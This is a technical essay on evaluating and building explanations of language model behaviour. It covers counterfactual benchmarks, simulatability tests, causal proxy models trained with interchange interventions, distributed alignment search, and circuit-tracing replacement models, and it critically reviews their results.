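Toker and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with human edits measures how well a method mimics human editing, not causal effects. This goes too far, because the target model's response to a human edit is a real effect of changing the text. The two benchmarks measure different effects. A minimal edit is enough to test what happens if an applicant deletes one sentence. Testing how the model would have treated the same applicant with a different background requires changing the other qualifications too, and a causal graph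 that gets those changes right.

### What synthetic text leaves open

Thirteen annotators checked samples of LIBERTy's texts. They could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. A target model can't respond to a concept that GPT-4o left out, so some of the measured effects for personal statements may be too small. The annotators gave the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how well they worked as counterfactuals.

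Fluent text can still be unlike anything people write. One applicant in LIBERTy writes, "My medium socioeconomic background has instilled in me a strong work ethic". Real applicants rarely label themselves this way, so a reader would have to infer their background from schools, jobs or hobbies. Explicit statements like this one make concepts easy to detect, and Toker and colleagues' concept classifiers were right 90% to 96% of the time after training on about 450 texts per dataset. A proxy that does well on LIBERTy could therefore do worse on real applications simply because g makes more mistakes there.

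Toker and colleagues reply that the data don't have to match the real world, because an explanation has to be faithful to the target model. This justifies using the measured effects as a reference for these texts. The methods may still rank differently on texts written by people, since the reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy shows that rankings can change.

### Predicting the target model from an explanation

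Many explanations don't themselves predict how changing a text will affect the target model's output. Researchers can still test such an explanation by giving it to someone who has to predict the output, which measures the explanation's simulatability. People are slow and expensive for this work, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead.

The simulator first receives a description of the task, such as inferring a person's occupation from a short biography, and possibly a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may also receive example texts with the target model's predictions and the concepts behind each prediction. It then predicts the target model's output on new texts, which come without explanations. The score is the share of correct predictions.

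Poché and colleagues tested 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, using four datasets and five target models. They compared five ways of finding concepts in the target model's internal states. Non-negative matrix factorization, which splits the states into parts that add up, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. Non-negative matrix factorization also ranked first with two Gemini models as simulators.

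However, explanations made no measurable difference when the simulator was given the real class names, evidently because it could do the task without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined both versions of the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose new texts so that the target model was right on exactly half, which means a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 without seeing any examples or explanations. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the target model's mistakes, so these simulators often made the same mistakes on their own.

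Adding explanations gave small gains with three of the four simulators, and a misleading explanation could score as high as a sensible one. To separate dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to concept words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another presented "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the dentist class. Both had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could help the simulator just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" whose only concepts were the class names. It contained no information about how the target model makes decisions, but it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and it beat every real method. They recommend including this baseline in future tests, along with more of the target model's mistakes. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters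 and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

ConSim also tests only unaltered texts, so a high score is evidence of fidelity but not of correct predictions about changes.

### Counterfactual experiments on real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues combined simulation with changed texts in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They used mostly real conversations between people and chatbots, and looked for behaviour whose cause nobody knew in advance.

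They sampled 30 responses to each prompt from a target model. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected behaviour and ran a series of experiments, usually 10 to 15, to find the cause. In each experiment it edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B described a piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

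Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and excluded claims with changes in between. This gap makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points even when the edit has no effect.

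They also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that a second attempt didn't reproduce. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing. The main results therefore concern behaviour with fairly clean causes, although the unfiltered claims led to the same conclusions.

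The researchers then gave another model a conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs, this predictor could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's internal states. An activation oracle answers questions about a state, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists its active features. The scores below are the probability that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

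| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. The autoencoder also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

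This result doesn't imply that proxies would fail, because a proxy does include the missing link, as a weight or an arrow. But a strong language model can often guess the effect of an edit just by reading the conversation, and those guesses are a demanding baseline that a useful proxy has to beat. LIBERTy has no comparable baseline.

The claims cover changes "in either direction", which also makes them a weaker test than LIBERTy's distances. A proxy could get the sign of every effect wrong and still receive a perfect score.

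Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour. On new claims, both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score. Training Qwen models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On new investigations, these explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident predictions that were wrong.

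To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on claims about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so at least for these two, an outsider could learn the effects of edits from examples as well as the target model could.

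## Training a proxy on pairs of original and changed texts

Researchers can use pairs of original and changed texts to train a proxy as well as to test one. Wu and colleagues introduced this approach in September 2022 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. Their causal proxy model is a neural network that receives an original review and a requested change, such as "service becomes positive". It predicts the target model's output on the changed review without receiving that review as input.

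### Why a perfect copy explains nothing

A proxy doesn't learn to do this by imitating the target model on original reviews, however good the imitation is. Even an exact copy of the target model, which has perfect fidelity, gives the right output for a rewritten review only after someone has written it. An analyst can't change service directly in the copy, because nobody knows which part of the copy corresponds to it.

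Wu and colleagues tested this with BERT. They took an exact copy, replaced part of its internal state with the same part of its state on a review that had the desired concept value, and treated the change in output as the predicted effect. The L2 distance from the true effects was 0.80, only slightly better than the 0.84 from using BERT's output on a randomly chosen review.

The S-Learner has four concept labels that can be switched. Its L2 distance for BERT was 0.74 when it was trained on original reviews alone, and fell only to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues added the edited reviews to its training data. The S-Learner uses each edited review as a separate example and never compares it with the original.

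### Two kinds of pairs

Because nobody can observe the true counterfactual review, Wu and colleagues use two substitutes, both from CEBaB.

- Human edits are the crowdworkers' rewritten reviews. The training set has 11,728 original and edited texts, which yield 19,684 pairs.
- Sampled pairs are two original reviews with the same labels for all but one concept. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could be paired with "Superb steak, lovely room and a charming host". The 1,755 original training reviews yield 74,574 such pairs, and nobody has to rewrite anything.

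For each pair, the researchers run the target model on both texts and record its outputs. The target model itself doesn't change during training.

### Naming the change in the input

As before, M is the target model, P is the proxy, x is the original review and x′ is the changed one. The S-Learner's imitation loss is ℓ(p, q), where p is the target model's output and q is the proxy's.

The input version of the causal proxy model adds a made-up word, t, to the end of the review. There is one such word for each concept and value, so four concepts with three values need twelve. The words have no meaning at first, and the proxy learns one for each during training. The total loss is

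L = ℓ(M(x), P(x)) + 3 · ℓ(M(x′), P(x; t))

The first term trains the proxy to match the target model's output on the original review. The second trains it to match the target model's output on the changed review, but the proxy receives only the original review and the word for the change.

Suppose the target model gives the review with the rude waiter a 30% chance of three stars, 60% of four and 10% of five. After a crowdworker makes the waiter friendly, the target model gives 20% for four stars and 80% for five. The proxy starts as a copy of the target model. If it ignores the new word, it predicts the old probabilities for the changed review, and ℓ in the second term is 1.94. The lowest possible value is 0.50, which the proxy reaches only if the new word changes its prediction to 20% and 80%.

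After training, an analyst can add the same word to a review that nobody has rewritten. The predicted effect is

P(x; t) − M(x)

The formula for a causal proxy model uses the target model's real output on the original review, which is available, instead of the proxy's imitation. Any error in predicting M(x′) therefore carries over in full to the estimated effect. The S-Learner subtracts its own output on the original review, so an error that is the same for both versions cancels out.

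### Swapping in a state from another review

The hidden-state version has no extra words. Wu and colleagues reserve a block of the proxy's internal state for each concept. For BERT, they use the state at the first position in the tenth of twelve layers. It has 768 numbers, which they divide into four blocks of 192. To change the service, they run the proxy on a second review s in which the service is good, copy the service block from that run, and paste it into the run on the original review. This is an interchange intervention, and the loss for it is

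ℓ(M(x′), P(x; C ← s))

where C ← s means that the block for concept C comes from s.

For the lobster review with the rude waiter, s could be "Bland pizza, but the staff couldn't have been kinder". The proxy processes the lobster review up to layer 10, receives the service block from the pizza review, and computes its prediction in layers 11 and 12. Training compares this prediction with the target model's output on the review with the friendly waiter. The proxy receives neither that review nor a word describing the change, so its only information about the better service comes from the pasted block. If the block also carried information about the bland pizza, the predicted rating would be too low and the loss would rise. Other training steps use other source reviews, and good service is the only thing they reliably have in common.

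Wu and colleagues give this loss three times the weight of the ordinary imitation loss. They also add a smaller loss, for which a separate small network predicts each concept's label from its block. Removing this smaller loss raised the L2 distance for BERT only from 0.45 to 0.47, whereas removing the loss for swaps raised it to 0.79, about the same as for the untrained copy.

When Wu and colleagues chose source reviews at random, regardless of their concept values, the distance rose from 0.47 to 0.72 for RoBERTa and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-2. This shows that the blocks carry information about the concept.

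### Results on CEBaB

The four target models were BERT, RoBERTa, the small version of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network. All had learned to rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars. The table gives L2 distances on the test set, where lower is better. In the GPT-3 column, GPT-3 rewrites the review and the target model rates the result.

| Target model and training pairs | S-Learner | GPT-3 | Input version | Hidden-state version |
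|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, human edits | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, human edits | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, human edits | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM, human edits | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BERT, sampled pairs | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, sampled pairs | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2, sampled pairs | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, sampled pairs | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

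Both versions beat the S-Learner in every row, and by a wide margin with human edits. Most differences between the two versions are no larger than the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues also chose the layer and block size by comparing test-set scores, which slightly favours the hidden-state version.

The remaining errors are substantial. A proxy has an L2 distance of 0.45 if it puts 32 percentage points of probability on the wrong star rating.

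Wu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from training on the effects of changes and not from having more data, since the same texts barely helped the S-Learner. That is plausible, but a causal proxy model also uses the whole text, while the S-Learner uses only four labels per review and so makes the same prediction for "decent lobster" as for "the best lobster of my life". The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the training method and how much from the fuller input.

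The cosine distances exaggerate the proxies' advantage. For BERT with human edits, they were 0.60 for the S-Learner and about 0.35 for the two proxies, but an untrained network with random weights scored 0.52. Subtracting M(x) causes this. If the target model gives four stars a fairly high probability, subtracting M(x) from almost any other prediction gives a large drop for four stars, and the true effect often includes such a drop too. The S-Learner doesn't benefit because it subtracts its own output instead. The L2 distance is a better guide, since the random network scored 0.81 on it.

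### What sampled pairs can teach

Sampled pairs are much cheaper than human edits but contain less information. The lobster review and the steak review share their labels for food, ambiance and noise, but nothing else about the lobster review helps predict how the target model rates the steak review. The best prediction is therefore the target model's average output over all reviews with the new combination of labels. A sufficiently flexible S-Learner would learn the same averages from unpaired reviews.

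Sampled pairs also consist of two separate texts rather than a text and its edited version. If expensive restaurants have better service and more enthusiastic reviewers, the steak review may get a higher rating because of its enthusiasm, but the proxy would attribute it to the service. A human edit mostly keeps the original diner's tone, so it doesn't have this problem.

For BERT, the hidden-state version reached 0.60 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human edits, although there were almost four times as many sampled pairs. Some of this gap may come from the test, because a proxy trained on crowdworkers' edits can learn editing habits that also shaped the test edits. Toker and colleagues' benchmark LIBERTy would be a useful check, but they did not include causal proxy models among the eight methods they tested. LIBERTy's training data contain no changed texts, so a proxy would have to learn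 from sampled pairs.

### Rewriting the review instead

When GPT-3 had human edits as examples, it matched the proxies for BERT and beat them for the LSTM. Wu and colleagues showed it six pairs in which a crowdworker had made the same kind of change, then gave it a new review to edit in the same way. In a review that complained about an "unresponsive" server and praised the food and the romantic atmosphere, GPT-3 made the server "attentive and responsive" and left the rest nearly unchanged.

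With four sampled pairs as examples, GPT-3 instead learned to write a different review. One diner wrote that she had looked forward to visiting a celebrity chef's restaurant with her husband but found the food "average at best". GPT-3 returned "The service was amazing and the food was alright." This changes what the review says about the service but also drops most of the disappointment, which explains why GPT-3 did much worse with sampled pairs.

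GPT-3 needed no training, and about 4,000 rewrites cost $50. Once trained, a causal proxy model is quicker to use because it makes a prediction without generating any text. But each new target model needs its own proxy, which Gat and colleagues call "a major disadvantage", whereas the same rewriting model works for every target model.

Gat and colleagues trained a small model, T5, to rewrite texts using CEBaB's human edits. Its L2 distance for BERT was 0.42 with one rewrite and 0.36 when they averaged over ten. They trained their own BERT and didn't test causal proxy models, so the comparison with the causal proxy model's 0.45 is only approximate. Still, it suggests that someone who has human edits and only wants accurate effect estimates can do at least as well by training a rewriter.

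### How much of the proxy a person can read

The main objection to calling this a human-readable proxy is that it is another neural network, about as large as the target model and initially identical to it. A person can read the twelve possible settings and, for any review, list the predicted effects of the eight possible changes, since each of the four concepts has two other values. But they can't see how the proxy arrives at these predictions. If the proxy is written as h(g(x)), it has no readable h. The S-Learner has one, but its predictions are much less accurate.

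Wu and colleagues argue that the hidden-state version is easier to interpret because an analyst can trace how each word affects the output through a given concept's block. They illustrate this with a review that criticizes the loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In a proxy trained without the label-reading loss, "loud" had the most negative influence through the noise block. "Friendly" and "waiter" had a positive influence through the service block, but so did "delicious". The original BERT showed no such pattern.

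More worryingly, in the full version, which also uses the label-reading loss, the food block's total contribution to a favourable rating was −0.88, even though the review praises the pasta. The contribution had been positive in each of the first six rounds of training. This is one review, and the method measures sensitivity to small changes, not the effect of swapping blocks, but the result shows that a block's label isn't a reliable guide to what the block contributes.

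The blocks may also encode information unrelated to their concepts. For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues use the last layer, where the four blocks together make up the entire state from which the proxy computes its rating. If the target model's output also depends on something else, such as a review's length, the proxy can reproduce that effect only by storing the information in a block labelled food, service, ambiance or noise.

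In another experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of food from a proxy for BERT by setting the food block to "unknown" for every review. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed as well. They suggest reducing these side effects in future work. Some are unavoidable, though, because concepts that tend to occur together share part of their correlation with the rating.

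### Replacing the target model with its proxy

Wu and colleagues propose using the proxy instead of the target model. A hospital or a review site would then run a model with built-in controls for individual concepts, and would not need to check whether the proxy matches the target.

This only makes sense if the proxy does the original task about as well. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the five ratings, for predicting the human star ratings with proxies trained on human edits.

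| Target model | Target's own score | Input version | Hidden-state version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The proxies lose almost nothing, except for the input version for the LSTM. They also predict their own responses to changed reviews somewhat better than the target model's. For BERT with human edits, the L2 distance fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for the input version and to 0.38 for the hidden-state version. With sampled pairs, it fell from 0.60 to 0.52 for the hidden-state version and stayed at 0.63 for the input version.

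This argument is reasonable for a company that trains its own classifier and can collect edited texts. The company would get switches that predict the classifier's behaviour fairly well, and the classifier would lose little accuracy. But the switches are only an approximate guide even to the network that contains them, since a distance of 0.38 still corresponds to 27 percentage points on the wrong rating. The rest of that network is as hard to read as the one it replaced.

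Replacing the target model with the proxy also doesn't help with decisions the target model has already made. An applicant rejected by a hiring model last year needs an explanation of that model. Equal F1 scores don't guarantee that the proxy would have rejected the same person, since two models can make the same number of mistakes on different cases.

Wu and colleagues started all their proxies with the target model's weights, which customers of a closed model can't access. The losses require only the target's outputs, so a proxy could start from a different network. It is unclear how well this would work, because Wu and colleagues' only test with random weights used an untrained network.

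### Later uses of the training method

Training with swapped internal states has since been used beyond restaurant reviews. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as a detector of offensive memes. Its explanations are sentences instead of concept values. The small version of GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal state and learns to write an explanation from examples written by people and GPT-4o. Another network then turns GPT-2's word scores back into an internal state, and a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts the class from that state.

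At each training step, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues randomly choose 20% of the neurons in these final layers and swap their values between two inputs. They do this in both the classifier and the copy, and penalize any difference between the two outputs. Wu and colleagues swap states only in the proxy and assign each block a concept. CAuSE doesn't assign concepts to neurons or train on pairs of original and changed inputs.

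Bandyopadhyay and colleagues test the explanations by shifting the classifier's internal state until its predicted class changes, then checking whether the explainer's class changes in the same way. Their score, out of 100, also depends on how often the explainer still produces a usable sentence. The full method scored higher than versions without the swaps in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, but its scores ranged from 25 to 81.

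The score covers only the predicted class, not the reason given in the explanation. For one antisemitic meme, the explainer correctly gave the class as offensive but wrote that the meme promotes stereotypes about Muslims. The classifier may have made this mistake, or GPT-2 may have produced a familiar phrase. When a classifier answered "yes" to whether a picture showed a storm, the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut. Confirming it would require showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

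The largest classifier they explained was built on Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion weights, whose text-generating layer they replaced with one that chooses a class. They leave models that generate text to future work. Wu and colleagues' largest target models had just over 100 million weights.

Nobody appears to have trained a causal proxy model for a current large language model. Starting from a copy of such a model requires access to its weights and a lot of computing power. The losses also assume a short list of possible outputs, such as a rating from one to five stars, so they would suit a large model that sorts job applications better than one that writes free-form answers. The closest recent work is by Karvonen and colleagues, whose Qwen and Llama models learned from thousands of examples to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues use a written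 description of the edit where Wu and colleagues used a made-up word, so their method isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts.

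## Matching a proxy to the model's internal computation

A proxy can predict a target model's output on every original and rewritten text and still misrepresent how the model computes it. Suppose a network takes three numbers and returns their sum. One proxy adds the first two numbers and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. Both match the network on every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can show which proxy, if either, resembles the network's internal computation.

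Some uses of a proxy require only correct predictions, as when a restaurant owner wants to know how politer waiters would affect a rating. But the claim that the target model first judges the service and then uses that judgement is about the model's intermediate steps, so it needs evidence from inside the network.

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a concept from a model's internal state, but the model may not use that concept to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, et al., 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A target model could likewise represent that a waiter was polite without using this for the rating. A stronger test changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes as the proxy predicts.

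### Swapping one sum for another

The Stanford AI Lab post works through such a test for the proxy that starts by adding the first two numbers. On [1, 3, 5], this proxy computes the intermediate sum S = 1 + 3 = 4 and returns 4 + 5 = 9. On [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. If an analyst replaces S in the first calculation with its value from the second, the proxy returns 9 + 5 = 14.

The analyst then guesses that a group of neurons, L, holds S in the network. They run the network on both inputs, copy the values of L from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], and let the later layers finish the calculation. If the guess is right, the network also returns 14. A result of 9 would suggest that the later layers ignore L, 15 that L already holds the full total, and 12 that L holds only the first number.

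This swap is an interchange intervention, which Wu and colleagues used to train the hidden-state version of their proxy. Here the network's weights stay fixed, and the swap tests a guess about how the network works.

A single match could be luck, so researchers try many swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the proxy give the same output:

IIA = average of [M(b; L ← s) = P(b; S ← s)]

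Here b is the input whose run the analyst alters, and s is the input that supplies the new value. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose four swaps on a network give these results.

| Altered run (b) | Source of the new value (s) | Proxy after the swap | Network after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
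| [2, 2, 1] | [7, 1, 3] | 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 |
| [1, 3, 5] | [9, 8, 2] | 17 + 5 = 22 | 12 |

Three of the four outputs match, so the accuracy is 75%. The last swap fails because L holds only the last digit of S, and the network stores the carried ten elsewhere. The analyst copied the 7 from 17 but not the ten, so the network computed 7 + 5.

Although this network adds perfectly, the accuracy over all inputs made of digits from 0 to 9 is 50.5%, because a swap works only if both sums carry a ten or neither does. An analyst who tested only sums below ten would have measured 100%. Copying L together with the neurons that hold the carried ten would raise the accuracy over all inputs to 100%. Accuracy can therefore be low even when the proxy is right, because the analyst chose the wrong location.

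The proxy meets the commuting condition for causal abstraction if the swaps match for every intermediate variable and every pair of inputs. Researchers can't test every pair on a real language model, so the measured accuracy depends on which swaps they choose.

### Searching for the place where a concept is stored

The earliest studies tried hand-picked groups of neurons one after another. Any subset of neurons could hold a concept, and the Stanford AI Lab post calls the number of possibilities astronomical. Researchers used probes to find promising places, then tested them with swaps. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues searched two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was right on 88% of the test sentences, and its states partly matched a proxy that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An LSTM was right on 46% and showed no such structure.

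A search over groups of neurons can miss a concept that shares its neurons with another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gives a sum that high (0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88), so the network is always right.

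Suppose an analyst thinks that h₁ holds the first input. Copying h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should then give "true", since both inputs would now count as 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The analyst's prediction fails for only this one of the 16 possible pairs of runs, so a small test could easily miss the error.

The network's state contains both inputs, but each neuron holds a mix of the two. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as coordinates of a point and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first rotated coordinate gives the right answer for all 16 pairs.

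Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions that a concept may occupy. A swap then changes the state to

h_new = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

where h_b is the state in the altered run, h_s is the state in the source run, and the columns of R are the chosen directions, all at right angles to one another. The formula replaces the part of the state that lies along these directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R until the target model's outputs after swaps match the proxy's as often as possible. The weights of the target model don't change.

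Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proxy's two concepts were whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. With 256 directions per concept in the ninth layer, every swap gave the predicted output. The best alignment that used whole neurons did so for 51% of swaps.

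These perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem. Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same pairs they used to learn the rotation, and the search can raise accuracy even in a random network with enough neurons. They could also split the directions for "implies" into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, with 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" side by side before computing how they relate. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish storing the two words from storing their relation, because swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation.

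### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case similar to the addition example in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama might answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might add 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both proxies always give the same month.

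Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find directions for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. In one type of swap, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before a block of neurons in layer 18. Just after that block, their accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer reached 100%. Llama therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that block.

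Feucht and colleagues copied internal states between different tasks to test whether Llama answers questions about months by ordinary addition. A state from "6+8=" made Llama answer a question about months with "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying in the opposite direction, from months to sums, produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting as correct a frequent error in which Llama wrote 114 instead of 14. States from month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is September, so the states must encode more than a position on a circle of twelve months.

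The swaps also helped to explain Llama's mistakes. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of swaps from questions it had answered wrongly, the copied state still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but then either failed to convert the sum to a month's number (here 6, for June) or converted it incorrectly. An analyst who saw only the wrong month could not tell which step had failed.

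This is strong evidence for the addition proxy, but only for one model and a narrow kind of question. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how Llama converts the sum into a month. For plain sums, swapping the inputs at the same point in layer 18 worked only about 60% of the time.

The same search can also find very little. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in column addition. On new problems, swaps produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The models may not represent a carry, or they may keep it in a place or form the search doesn't cover.

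### Testing a fitted proxy from the inside

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, first fitted a readable proxy to a model's outputs and then looked for the proxy's concepts inside the model. They asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, where the larger number has the smaller unit. The models seemed to rely on rough cues, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger, rather than converting both lengths to the same unit as a careful person would.

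For Qwen3-4B-Base, a linear regression on a broad set of such cues explained 88.6% of the variance in how strongly the model preferred one answer, compared with 69.0% for a regression on the true ratio of the lengths. When the lengths were nearly equal, the direction of the two cues alone explained 76.3% of the variance, while the true ratio explained only 2.2%.

Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to take the difference between the numbers from one question and the difference between the units from another, and copy both into a third. At every layer they report, these swaps gave the predicted answer more often than swaps based on other concepts, such as the two lengths converted to a common unit. This suggests that the model represents and uses both differences.

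The swaps support the proxy's choice of concepts but don't test the rough rule it uses to combine them. To predict the answer after a swap, Sasaki and colleagues added the two differences exactly, which is the correct way to compare lengths, whereas the regression had fitted best with rough versions of the cues.

### Replacement models

In all these studies, a person proposed the concepts before looking for them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's internal states and works out the concepts afterwards. Its method, developed at Anthropic, builds a replacement model in which readable parts perform some of the target model's computation.

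Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which transforms the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any word. Each one responds to the state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

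Σ (MLP output − reconstructed output)² + penalty for active features

summed over the layers. The replacement model keeps the original attention parts and uses the reconstructed outputs in place of the MLPs.

Researchers name the features from the texts that activate them, as they do with other patterns learned from internal states, but they also look at the words that each feature makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. They also combined features by hand. For example, they treated three features that responded to different uses of the word "digital" as one, because only the word's first letter mattered for completing an acronym.

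The largest set for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a time on average, and its reconstruction error was 11.5%. A set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active at a time, and its error was 21.7%.

These errors add up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original got wrong or was very confident about. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on a narrow set of prompts about the memory of AI agents, using a much smaller set of transcoders on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

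To study one prompt, researchers keep the attention patterns from the original run and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reproduce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model can match the original's internal states exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the features, because the corrections would produce it even if the features reproduced nothing, by supplying the entire MLP output.

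Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the model's output the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features, without passing through a correction. The completeness score gives partial credit for steps that depend mostly on features. In one representative case, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open version of the method, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

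Completeness, the more generous score, can hide serious gaps in what the features capture. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a model and kept using the old features. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 but completeness fell by only 0.06, because the corrections made up for what the features missed. So even a tiny change to a model can make its replacement model outdated.

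### Do the features have the predicted effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their explanations by changing features in the original model. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, the replacement model shows one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected if the two paths are separate. But the explanation doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. The last digit of 98 would fit 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

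Across many prompts, one feature's influence on another in the replacement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. This correlation is high enough to pick out promising explanations, but each one still needs its own test.

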